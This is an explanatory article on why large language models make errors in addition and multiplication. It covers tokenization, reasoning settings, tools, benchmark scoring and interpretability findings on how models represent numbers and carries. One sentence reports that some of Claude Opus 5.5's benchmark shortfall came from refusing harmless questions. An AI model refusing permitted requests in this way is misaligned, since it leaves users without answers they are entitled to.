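# The limits of large language models in arithmetic, instruction following, editing and games

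## How a language model answers, and what counts as a limit

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large amount of writing and computer code to predict what comes next, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on large language models, and the most capable models available at a given date are called frontier models. In 2026 frontier models do original mathematics, but they also make mistakes in tasks that a patient schoolchild could do, such as adding two long numbers, following every item in a list of instructions, changing one paragraph of a document without altering the others, or finishing a children's video game.

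On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the check a day later. Yet three weeks before the announcement, Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, had reported that GPT-6.1 Sol got three of 220 arithmetic problems wrong. All three were very long sums, and the wrong answers looked just like the correct ones. Part of the difference is that Lean rejects a faulty step, so the step can be tried again, but no such check catches a mistake in the six-hundredth column of a sum before it reaches the answer.

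This unevenness is usually called the jagged frontier. The frontier is the boundary between what a model does well and what it does badly, and it is jagged because two tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) introduced the term in a field experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, some of whom worked with GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. On a business case designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong, 84.5% of the consultants without AI reached the correct answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with it. The consultants evidently had trouble telling which side of the frontier a task was on.

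GPT-4 is long obsolete, but newer models show the same pattern. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test from Google DeepMind, has 544 short questions that most people can answer in a minute or so, many of them about pictures. People working without calculators did worst on the mathematical questions and best on the visual ones. Eighteen recent models showed the reverse order, from 98% correct on mathematics down to 83% on vision. A person's sense of what is easy is therefore a poor guide to what a model will get right.

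### From question to answer

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of how frontier models add, used questions of the form "What is A + B? Write just the answer." For example, A could be 48275 and B could be 31946.

Before the question reaches the model, software splits it into tokens. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes. It can be a word, part of a word, or a group of up to three digits. The software for GPT-5 groups digits in threes from the left, so 48275 becomes 482 and 75, and 31946 becomes 319 and 46. Other models receive one token per digit.

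The tokens then go through the network once, from input to output, in what is called a forward pass. This produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. Software picks one token from among the highest-scoring ones, usually with a little randomness, which is why the same question can get different answers. The software adds that token to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end.

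The correct answer to 48275 + 31946 is 80221, which the model produces as 802 and then 21. This order makes the sum harder because the first part depends on a carry from the second. Adding 482 and 319 gives only 801, and the missing 1 is carried from 75 + 46, which is 121. A person adding on paper starts at the right, so they already have the carry when they need it. The model has to work out the carry inside the network, in the same single pass that produces 802.

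A network has a fixed number of layers, so each pass performs a fixed number of successive operations, however hard the next token is to predict. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) illustrates this on a small scale. A network with six layers and about 10.6 million parameters added two numbers almost perfectly. It got single-digit products right but failed every long multiplication, because the last line of the working required it to add as many as nine numbers in one pass.

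Only the text carries over from one pass to the next. The context window is the text that a model can read at one time, including its own earlier output. The model cannot read anything outside it unless other software puts it back, so it uses what it writes as working memory. A chain of thought is the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. For the example, it might be "75 + 46 = 121, keep 21, carry 1; 482 + 319 + 1 = 802". Each step is small, and when the model begins its answer, both parts of it, 802 and 21, are already in the context window to copy.

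A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of thought, often hidden from the user, before answering. Telling it to write only the answer restricts the visible reply but does not necessarily stop the hidden reasoning. Many of these models have an effort setting that controls how much they write. On the questions Kelly and colleagues used, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 204 tokens of reasoning at the highest setting they ran and 14 at the lowest.

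A model can also get around the single pass by using tools. It writes a request in a fixed format, such as one for a Python interpreter to compute 48275 + 31946. The interpreter computes the sum, and the result enters the context window, where the model can read it. The software that manages this exchange is called the harness. It supplies the model's inputs, tools and memory and carries out its actions.

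### One sum under three conditions

If the model must answer immediately and misses the carry, its first token is 801 and the answer is 80121, which is off by 100. If it can write out steps, it writes down the carry before starting the answer. If it has a calculator, it only needs to write the request correctly and copy the result.

Frontier models now seldom make mistakes in arithmetic with five-digit numbers, but on harder problems their accuracy varies widely with how much they reason. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) tested GPT-5 on the same kinds of arithmetic with minimal and with maximal reasoning, and counted an answer as correct if its first 15 significant digits were right.

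| GPT-5 | Minimal reasoning | Maximal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 76.6% | 98.4% |
| Multiplication | 14.2% | 97.8% |
| Division | 6.6% | 91.4% |

Whether GPT-5 can multiply depends on a setting. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained less, rising from 20.6% to 42.2% on multiplication.

The calculator helps more, but it does not prevent every error. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code, it usually wrote a short Python script, and it was the only system they tested whose accuracy stayed close to 100% as the numbers grew. The remaining errors occurred when the model did not use the tool or miscopied the result. Commercial chatbots now often call tools for larger calculations, as *Close enough?* (2026) notes, so their users may rarely encounter the error rate of a model working without tools.

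### Three claims that sound alike

Saying that a model "can't do" something may mean any of three things. Inability means that it fails under every condition anyone could arrange. A default failure means that it fails as people ordinarily run it but would succeed with more reasoning, a tool or a different prompt. Inconsistency means that it succeeds only some of the time. GPT-5's 14.2% on multiplication is a default failure, though it could easily be reported as an inability. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) similarly distinguishes tasks on which a model fails decisively from tasks on which it looks adequate but is unstable.

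Inability is the hardest of these to establish, because nobody can test every condition. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gave models 32 attempts at each arithmetic problem and still cautions that the unsolved ones are not necessarily impossible. The strongest recent evidence of inability probably comes from visual tasks. *An Exam for Active Observers* tested six frontier models at their highest effort settings on 17 kinds of task, such as counting the separate regions in an image. GPT-5.5 came first with 9 correct answers out of 85, and it scored zero on 11 of the 17 kinds. Three people averaged 96.1%. Even this evidence is limited, because there were only five questions of each kind and newer models have since replaced all six.

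"Cannot" is also ambiguous, since it may refer to a particular trained model or to any network of that design. The small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct adds less accurately as numbers get longer, and further training on practice sums did not stop the decline. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote a procedure for addition directly into the model's weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes. The altered model correctly answered every problem in a held-back test, with numbers of up to 30 digits, without writing out any steps. It can still fail on rare sums with long runs of awkward columns, but a network of this design can evidently hold a far better method of addition than ordinary training had given it.

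Default failures are easier to demonstrate, since one only has to change a setting. Kelly and colleagues grouped their questions into 136 families, each with four versions that differ in names, order or layout, and measured how often a model got everything in a family right on repeated attempts. On mathematical and algorithmic families, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 97.5% at high effort and 55.1% at low effort. On visual families it scored 69.9% at high effort and 66.8% at low effort, so low effort does not explain a poor score there.

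Inconsistency takes repeated trials to see. Each model in that study answered each version of a question six times. If *c* of the six answers are correct, the chance that four of them drawn at random are all correct is C(*c*, 4)/C(6, 4), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. A model that gets a question right five times in six thus scores 5/15, or one third. The score for a family is the product of the scores for its four versions, which amounts to asking for sixteen correct answers in a row. This is a harsh standard, and it spreads the models out:

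| Model | Correct on a single attempt | Correct on all sixteen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Some of Claude's shortfall, 4.4 points of it, comes from refusals to answer harmless questions.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the underlying ability, since they got at least one correct answer in nearly every family. That seems a generous test, because one success in sixteen attempts is enough, even if it comes on the easiest version. The results for GPT-6.2 Astra suggest a different reading. It answered 97.5% of individual questions correctly in all four runs and 97.9% in at least one, so there were almost no questions that it got right in some runs and wrong in others. Nearly all its remaining errors are on questions that it gets wrong every time, even though it gets close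 variants of them right every time. Rewording these questions might help, but asking them again would not. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from consistent failures like these and half from variation between runs. The consistent failures are not limited to one company's model. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions caused hardly any errors.

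### What a score measures

Most figures in this field are accuracies, the share of problems in a sample that a model answers correctly. Bie and colleagues, for instance, drew 100 random sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits. If a model's true accuracy at one length is 90%, the standard error on 100 sums is √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or 3 percentage points, so chance alone could easily produce a score anywhere from 84% to 96%. Small gaps between models are therefore often not evidence of a real difference.

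The source of the sample also matters. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a trial panel had failed, so their percentages do not estimate how often a model errs in ordinary use. The percentages are still good for comparing models and finding weak spots.

The model's answers then have to be marked. A short program can mark sums, though writing one involves choices. The one that Bie and colleagues wrote deletes commas, finds the string of digits closest to the true sum and accepts the answer only if the two match exactly. If the true sum is 1234, it accepts "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999" and rejects "1 234", because of the space. Where answers vary more in form, researchers often use another language model as a judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the answers for *Humanity's First Exam*, and when Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed those marked wrong, it flagged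 about 3% as possibly correct. This suggests that few of the failures were marking errors, but the audit covered only failures, so it cannot show how many wrong answers the judge accepted.

A score also needs a model version, a date and the settings so that it can be compared with other scores. *LLM Mental Math*, an informal check that the GitHub user sanand0 (2025) ran in May 2025, marked no model correct on 987,654,321 multiplied by 123,456,789. In June 2026 GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got it right five times out of five. By then it was false that language models cannot multiply nine-digit numbers. It may have been false in 2025 too, because the marking script used a product that JavaScript had rounded and so may have marked a correct answer wrong. Nobody reran the older models to check.

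Researchers cannot always rerun them. Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash before Kelly and colleagues began their evaluation and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so they had to leave out the older model. Different settings can change the same model's score. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 did better on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar puzzle games, after a change to two settings, one that keeps the model's earlier reasoning and one that condenses a long context. A high score may also come partly from memory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that many common tests are contaminated, meaning that the models' training data included the test questions. Newly generated random sums largely avoid this problem, which is one reason researchers who study these failures often start with addition.

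## How a model adds two numbers and where the sum goes wrong

### Numbers inside the network

A network replaces each token with a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in GPT-J, an open model from 2021). Each layer adds something to the list, and the last layer turns it into scores for the next token. Training produces a regular pattern in the lists for successive numbers, such as 36 and 37, although developers do not specify one. Parts of the list rise and fall in waves as one counts upward, most strongly with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Researchers call these waves Fourier features. A wave that repeats every 10 has the same value at 6, 16 and 36, so it records the last digit, and a wave that repeats every 2 records whether the number is even.

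In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) showed how a model uses the waves to add. They trained GPT-2-XL further on sums of numbers up to 260, until it got 99.74% of unseen sums right, and then examined how its parts contributed to an answer. When the model added 15 and 93, some parts raised the scores of all numbers near 108, while others raised the scores of all even numbers, or of all numbers ending in 8. Only 108 gained from all of them. The long waves are too flat around their peak to separate 108 from 107, so the model also needs the short ones. The same network trained on sums without first learning from ordinary text developed no such waves and was less accurate.

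Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) give a more exact description in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied three mid-sized models adding numbers from 0 to 99, and found that nine quantities capture most of what the models use to represent a number *a*. One is *a* itself, and the other eight are cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for the periods *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, and the steady growth of *a* stretches the circle into a helix, like the thread of a screw.

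Adding then works like turning a dial, so the method is called the Clock algorithm. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36 degrees. For 36 + 59, the 6 is at 216 degrees and the 9 is at 324. They add up to 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, which points to 5. This gives the last digit of 95 without any carrying, and the longer period and the straight-line part give the sum's approximate size.

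To check that the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave them a sum, replaced the internal state for the first number with the helix value for a different number, and measured how far the answer shifted toward the new sum. It shifted almost as far as when they inserted the model's own state for the different number. They could not find the step that combines the two angles, so that part of the account is still a conjecture.

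GPT-J seems to benefit from representing numbers as a helix rather than a straight line. A straight line also fits the numbers very well (R² = 0.997), but adding along it gives the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, while GPT-J itself is right more than 80% of the time. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was too low by exactly 10 in 45.7% of cases and too high by exactly 10 in 27.9%. Missed carries are probably not the cause, because Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the units digits were no more likely to produce a carry in those sums than in others. A likelier cause is that when the correct answer is 95, for example, a wave with period 10 also raises the scores of 85 and 105.

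Waves in a system's representation of numbers don't show that it can add. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found them in every system it examined, including Llama-4, DeepSeek-V3 and even a plain count of how often each number occurs in text, which cannot add. A more informative test is whether a simple classifier can read a number's remainder (for example, its last digit, the remainder after dividing by 10) from the representation. The classifier did this almost perfectly in language models from 124 million to 671 billion parameters. In an older type of network trained on the same text, the waves were stronger but the classifier did no better than chance.

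### Several rough methods at once

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied single neurons, the smallest computing units of a network, and found a less orderly process. For 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama3-8B activates because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to an even first number or to a particular remainder. No neuron computes 158, but many of them each add a little to its score. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic, and 91% of the most important ones fitted a rule a person could state.

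Switching off all the neurons that follow one rule cut accuracy on the problems that rule covers by an average of 29 points, from 95%, so the other rules partly compensate for the loss. The problems the model got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons than the ones it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. But on the problems it got wrong, those neurons together raised the correct answer's score by less, and a wrong number could score higher.

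The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to even results may well be detecting the wave with period 2, and Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the Clock could be one of several methods. Their evidence for it was weakest in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of their three models. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where one path estimates the size of 36 + 59 while another works out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, so a model's explanation of its arithmetic is poor evidence of how it calculated the answer.

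All these experiments used small numbers, most of them short enough to fit in one token. Longer sums add the problem of carries.

### Why the order of writing matters

Consider two sums that differ by one unit:

4,726 + 5,273 = 9,999

4,726 + 5,274 = 10,000

In the first sum, every column adds up to 9 and nothing carries. In the second, the units column adds up to 10, and the carry makes every column to its left add up to 10 as well. Every digit of the answer changes, and the answer is one digit longer. Since a model writes the leftmost digits first, it has to compute whether the last column carries before it writes anything. If its tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, its first token must be 999 for the first sum and 100 for the second.

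Such sums are rare. A column stops a carry if its two digits add up to 8 or less, and starts one if they add up to 10 or more. It passes on a carry from the right only if they add up to exactly 9, which is true of 10 of the 100 possible digit pairs. A model that looks only one column ahead will therefore usually be right.

According to *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025), small models look only one column ahead when they add. Baeumel and colleagues tested Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B on three-digit sums such as 147 + 255. The tens digits, 4 and 5, add up to 9, so a one-column lookahead has to guess whether the answer starts with 3 or 4. They calculated that this rule would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to the 94.6% to 98.0% they measured for Mistral and Gemma. But their calculation treats all 19 possible column totals as equally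 likely. Since 9 is the most common total, the rule should score about 95%, and the models mostly did a little better.

The study's more direct tests are more convincing. Errors in the first digit were concentrated in sums whose tens column added to 9, whether or not the units column produced a carry. While Mistral and Gemma were producing the hundreds digit, a classifier trained to read the answer's units digit from their internal state succeeded less than 24% of the time, so the models had apparently hardly begun to compute that digit. Llama-3, which writes three digits per token, had the same trouble when a carry had to travel two columns to reach the first token. The study did not test larger models, which may look further ahead.

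### Digits in groups of three

How a number is split into tokens also affects how accurately the model adds. GPT-3's tokenizer gave strings that were common in its training text their own tokens, so 710 could have its own token even if 711 did not. Llama 1 and 2 used one token per digit, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 grouped digits in threes from the left.

Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, showed how much the grouping of digits can affect accuracy. In 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, grouping from the left splits the two numbers into 830, 208, 0 and 352, 945, 6, but the answer into 118, 315, 36. The answer has one more digit, so its groups don't line up with those of the numbers being added. Commas force the groups to start from the right, as in 8,302,080, which lines them up. With commas, GPT-3.5's accuracy on sums of seven to nine digits rose from 75.6% to 97.8%, and GPT-4's from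 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators, such as a # sign, worked about as well, so the benefit came from the grouping rather than the familiarity of commas.

Without separators, GPT-3.5 got 8.25% of sums right when the answer was longer than both numbers. Nearly all the wrong answers had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. The number of carries made little difference. Almost all the remaining errors were off by one, usually in the last digit of a token, where the carry depends on a token the model has not yet written.

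### Errors on sums of up to 100 digits

Bie and colleagues extended this analysis to much longer sums. They tested Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B on their 10,000 random problems. Without a code tool, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models already made noticeable errors at 20 digits.

No reasoning setting is reported for any model, and GPT-5's accuracy on addition depends heavily on that setting, so the error rates do not show the best these models could do. The kinds of error are more informative than the rates, and two kinds account for most of the errors.

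A misalignment error occurs when the model adds the numbers as if one of them had been shifted left or right. The true sum of 555555 and 123456 is 679011. If the first number is shifted one place to the left, the sum becomes 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006. Bie and colleagues counted a wrong answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched the sum produced by shifting one number up to ten places in either direction, unless the answer repeated one of the two original numbers. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time.

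A close carry is a column whose total, including any carry coming in, is 9 or 10, so an error of one can wrongly add or drop the carry. Bie and colleagues looked at the first wrong digit from the left in each answer. They counted a close-carry error if that digit was one too high and the column to its right totalled 9, or one too low and that column totalled 10. For 11 + 19 = 30, any answer from 20 to 29 counts as a close-carry error.

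| Model | Digits per token | Share of errors that are misalignments or close carries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | up to 3 | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o | up to 3 | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | up to 3 | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 60.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 55.6% |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mainly misaligned the numbers. Some of the other errors were runaway answers, at least 1.5 times as long as the true sum and sometimes thousands of digits long. More than a third of GPT-5's errors were neither close carries nor misalignments. These categories describe the errors but don't establish their cause. The type of error matters to anyone checking the result, because a misaligned answer is wrong almost throughout, while a close-carry error may change only a digit or two in the middle of a long number.

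Misalignment is evidently connected with how numbers are split into tokens. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often misaligned digits by three places, the width of a full token, and the Gemini and Gemma models by one. GPT-5 was also more accurate when the numbers' length was a multiple of three. A 48-digit number fills 16 tokens exactly, but a 49-digit number leaves a single digit in a seventeenth. The short token probably makes place value harder to track. For example, 75 + 46 = 121 fits in a full token without a carry, but in a two-digit token at the end of a number it carries a 1.

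Models that give every digit its own token misaligned numbers more often overall, so single-digit tokens do not solve the problem. Bie and colleagues suggest that long tokens may help, and that the harm comes from mixing tokens of different lengths.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose a model makes mistakes only on close carries, and gets each one wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then gets all *n* close carries in a sum right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

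In a middle column of a long random sum with no carry coming in, the total is 9 for ten of the 100 possible digit pairs and 10 for nine of them. With a carry, the total is 9 for nine pairs and 10 for ten. Either way, 19 of the 100 pairs make a close carry, so *n* is about 9.5 for a 50-digit sum. If *p* is 2%, the chance of a correct answer is 0.98^9.5, or about 83%, and at 100 digits it falls to 68%. To get 99% of 50-digit sums right, the model would have to miss only about one close carry in a thousand.

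The formula could fit many falling curves, so Bie and colleagues tested its assumption that misses are independent. They took sums with exactly 15 close carries, leaving out those with other kinds of error, and counted how many of the carries a model got right before its first miss. If the misses are independent, the chance of exactly *i* successes before the first miss is (1 − *p*)ⁱ*p*. Gemma 3 27B's results matched this closely, and the other models' results matched it roughly. Several models did better than predicted at the last close carry, nearest the units, where the fewest columns remain to look ahead to. Independence is therefore a good approximation, but it does not explain why a model misses a close carry.

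### Carrying as a noisy estimate

*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation called noisy quantisation. In this account, the model estimates the combined contribution of the columns to the right as a continuous quantity, the carry potential Φ. It then rounds Φ down to get the carry, instead of working out carries column by column. Φ at a given position is the digit total of the next column to the right divided by 10, plus that of the column after it divided by 100, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so Φ at the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the correct carry, 1.

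If the estimate is slightly off, 1.51 still rounds to 1, but a potential close to a whole number may round the wrong way. Wen and colleagues assume that the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If δ is the fractional part of Φ, and Q(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds *x*, the chance of an error is

Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

They tested this on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers with Qwen3-4B, a small open model that reads one digit per token. Errors were most common near whole-number potentials and rare halfway between them. The best fit put the noise at σ ≈ 0.05, and the curve explained 80% of the variation in the error rate. With that much noise, a potential of 0.9 produces an error about 2% of the time and a potential of 0.95 about 16%. For 4,726 + 5,273 the potential to the left of the first column is 0.9999, and for 4,726 + 5,274 it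 is exactly 1, so the model would make an error there about half the time in either sum.

This fits well with Bie and colleagues' measurements. In a sum of two numbers, a column total of 9 gives a potential between 0.9 and 1, and a total of 10 gives one between 1 and 1.1, so their close carries are the cases nearest the threshold. Averaged over that range, noise of 0.05 makes *p* about 20%. A *p* of 2% would require roughly a tenth of that noise. However, the simple formula gives every close carry the same risk, while under noisy quantisation a 9 followed by another 9 is much more likely to cause an error than a 9 followed by a 0.

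Wen and colleagues trained classifiers to read the column total and the carry from Qwen3-4B's internal state, then rebuilt each digit from the two. The rebuilt digits were correct 86.7% of the time, about the same as the model's own output. Supplying the true column total raised accuracy to 90.5%, and supplying the true carry raised it to 96.0%. So the model mostly adds the digits in a column correctly but loses accuracy on the carry. When the researchers pushed the internal state toward a higher carry, the digit changed, and a smaller push was enough when the state was already near a boundary.

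How far this extends is uncertain because the evidence comes mainly from small models that read single digits, and *Close enough?* found that the curve fitted multiplication worse than a flat line did. It also does not explain misalignment.

Newer models have superseded all those Bie and colleagues tested. The three strongest language models in Mohsenvand's October 2026 comparison made errors only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. A 1,000-digit sum has about 190 close carries, so a model that missed one in a thousand of these carries would get about 17% of such sums wrong.

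## Why multiplication fails without written steps

Adding two four-digit numbers takes four small additions, with carries of at most 1. Multiplying them takes sixteen small multiplications, because each digit of one number multiplies every digit of the other. The carries can also be much larger. In 9,999 × 9,999, one column produces a carry of 35.

The table works out 1,234 × 5,678 = 7,006,652 one column at a time, from the units upward.

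| Column | Digit products | Column sum | Carry in | Total | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 4×8 | 32 | 0 | 32 | 2 | 3 |
| Tens | 4×7 + 3×8 | 52 | 3 | 55 | 5 | 5 |
| Hundreds | 4×6 + 3×7 + 2×8 | 61 | 5 | 66 | 6 | 6 |
| Thousands | 4×5 + 3×6 + 2×7 + 1×8 | 60 | 6 | 66 | 6 | 6 |
| Ten thousands | 3×5 + 2×6 + 1×7 | 34 | 6 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| Hundred thousands | 2×5 + 1×6 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
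| Millions | 1×5 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

To multiply 1,234 by 5,678, a model that writes the highest digit first has to start with the 7 in 7,006,652. The millions column contributes only 5 of it. The other 2 is carried from the hundred-thousands column, which totals exactly 20. That total includes a carry from the ten-thousands column, which totals exactly 40. If either total were 1 lower, the answer would start with a 6. Changing the last digit of 5,678 to 2 is enough to cause this, since 1,234 × 5,672 is 6,999,248.

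The middle digits of a product nearly always depend on the columns to their right, because the carry into a column changes that column's digit unless the carry is a multiple of 10. In a sum, by contrast, a column passes on a carry from further right only if its own digits add up to 9.

The waves that help models add are also less useful for multiplying. A network can add two numbers one wave at a time, but *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can't multiply them this way. Computing any one wave of the product requires several waves from both numbers, and amounts to multiplying the digits pairwise and then carrying. The proof covers representations that hold a whole number in one token, so it applies only loosely to models that read long numbers in pieces.

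### How a small network can learn to multiply

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) compares a network that learned to multiply four-digit numbers with one of the same design that did not. Both were transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, and had two layers with four attention heads per layer. An attention head is the part of a layer that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one.

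The first network trained on 80,800 questions and answers, with no steps in between. It got about 1% of new products right, although 81% of its digits were correct. The errors were concentrated in the middle digits. If they had been spread evenly over the answer's eight digits, about 0.81⁸, or 19%, of the products would have been entirely right. The network soon learned the two lowest digits and the highest, later learned the third lowest, and never learned the other four. Longer training did not help, and a network with 12 layers did no better. Bai and colleagues had reversed all the numbers so that the network read and wrote the lowest digit first, so the order of writing was not the cause.

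The second network learned by implicit chain of thought, a training method in which a model first learns to write out the steps and then learns to answer without them. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced the idea and used it to raise GPT-2 Medium's accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 2% to 96%. Deng, Choi and Shieber simplified the method in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024). For 12 × 34, their model first learns to write 48 + 360 before the answer, 408. They then delete the first token of the steps from the training examples, train the model further, and repeat until the answer directly follows the question.

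With this method, GPT-2 Small, which has only 117 million parameters, got 99% of nine-digit products right without writing any steps. When it trained on answers alone, it got 29% of four-digit products right and no nine-digit ones. Even with this method, the model could not learn to omit every step for eleven-digit products.

Bai and colleagues' two-layer network, trained this way, got 100% of four-digit products right. They then examined how it did so. The key quantity is the running sum, which is the "Total" in the table above. If *s*ₖ is the sum of the digit products in column *k* and *r*ₖ₋₁ is the carry coming in, then

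running sum = *s*ₖ + *r*ₖ₋₁

Dividing the running sum by 10 gives a remainder, which is the digit to write, and a whole-number quotient, which is the next carry. A linear formula could estimate the running sum much more accurately from the successful network's internal state than from the failed network's.

The successful network gathers the digit pairs for each answer digit in two stages. In the first layer, each attention head reads two digits, usually one from each number, and stores information about the pair at the position of the current token. In the second layer, the heads retrieve the pairs required for the next answer digit. For example, the hundreds digit of 1,234 × 5,678 depends on 2×8, 3×7 and 4×6. The network stores the first pair at the position of the 8 and the other two at the position of the 6. The pairs for the tens column, which contribute to the carry, are at the position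 of the first digit of the answer. In the failed network, the scores for the middle digits of the answer did not depend on the lower digits of the question as they should.

Bai and colleagues also found a way to repair ordinary training. Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. They added a second loss for errors in the running sum:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × average of (predicted running sum − true running sum)²

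Here λ sets how much the second part counts. With this addition, the two-layer network reached 99% accuracy without training on written steps. Two layers are therefore enough to multiply four-digit numbers, but ordinary training did not find weights that do it. This fix works only for multiplication, and someone has to know in advance which intermediate quantity the network should track.

### Is distance the problem?

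Bai and colleagues blame long-range dependencies. The information needed for a middle digit is scattered over many earlier tokens, and ordinary training does not lead the network to collect it. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the distance comes from writing the numbers in a line, not from multiplication itself. Wei laid out the digit products of two binary numbers in a grid and trained a network with 321 parameters to update each cell using only its neighbours. After training on numbers of up to 6 binary digits, the network got every test product right, with numbers of up to 4,096 binary digits.

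In Wei's experiment, the grid already contained all the digit products at the start, and the network updated it about 4,100 times for the longest numbers. A language model that answers immediately has only a fixed number of layers to compute with. Wei's result therefore fits the explanation that language models lack successive steps at least as well as the explanation that the layout is wrong. A transformer trained on the same grid learned the single update perfectly but failed when it had to repeat it.

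However, the format of the text affects accuracy. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a six-layer network with 4.8 million parameters on a million four-digit products, written with the highest digit first. When the digits ran together, the network got 1% right. With a space between digits, it got 89% right in the best of three runs and about 80% in the other two, without written steps or an added loss term.

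A likely reason is that the network predicts each digit from its internal state at the token before it. If that token is another digit, the state has to represent that digit as well as compute the next one, whereas at a space it only has to compute the next one. Satariyan and colleagues tested this by replacing the state at one of the spaces with the state from a problem that had a different carry. The predicted digit changed to match the new carry in up to 84% of cases. But the spaces also give the network more tokens to compute with, and the experiment does not show whether the benefit comes from this or from having positions that don't also represent a digit. Even with the spaces, the network learned the middle digits last, and its remaining errors were nearly always off by one.

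### Errors that keep the right parity

Small language models make a different kind of error. *Close enough?* tested five of them on 16,991 multiplication problems, ranging from one-digit by one-digit to three-digit by four-digit. The prompt was just the two numbers and an equals sign, and the models could write at most ten tokens.

Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average, so it usually got the size of the product about right. In the tens column, 92.7% of its 3,542 wrong digits had the right parity (even if the correct digit was even, odd if it was odd). Random errors would match 44.4% of the time, because only four of the nine possible wrong digits have the right parity. In the two highest columns, by contrast, 64% and 85% of the wrong digits were off by one, which always changes the parity.

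| Model | Products correct | Wrong tens digits with the right parity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4% | 67.9% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 28.8% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.0% | 45.2% |

One explanation is that the model retains a wave with period 2, which records whether the digit is odd or even, after it has lost the exact digit. This is a conjecture, because the study examined only the models' answers, not their internal states.

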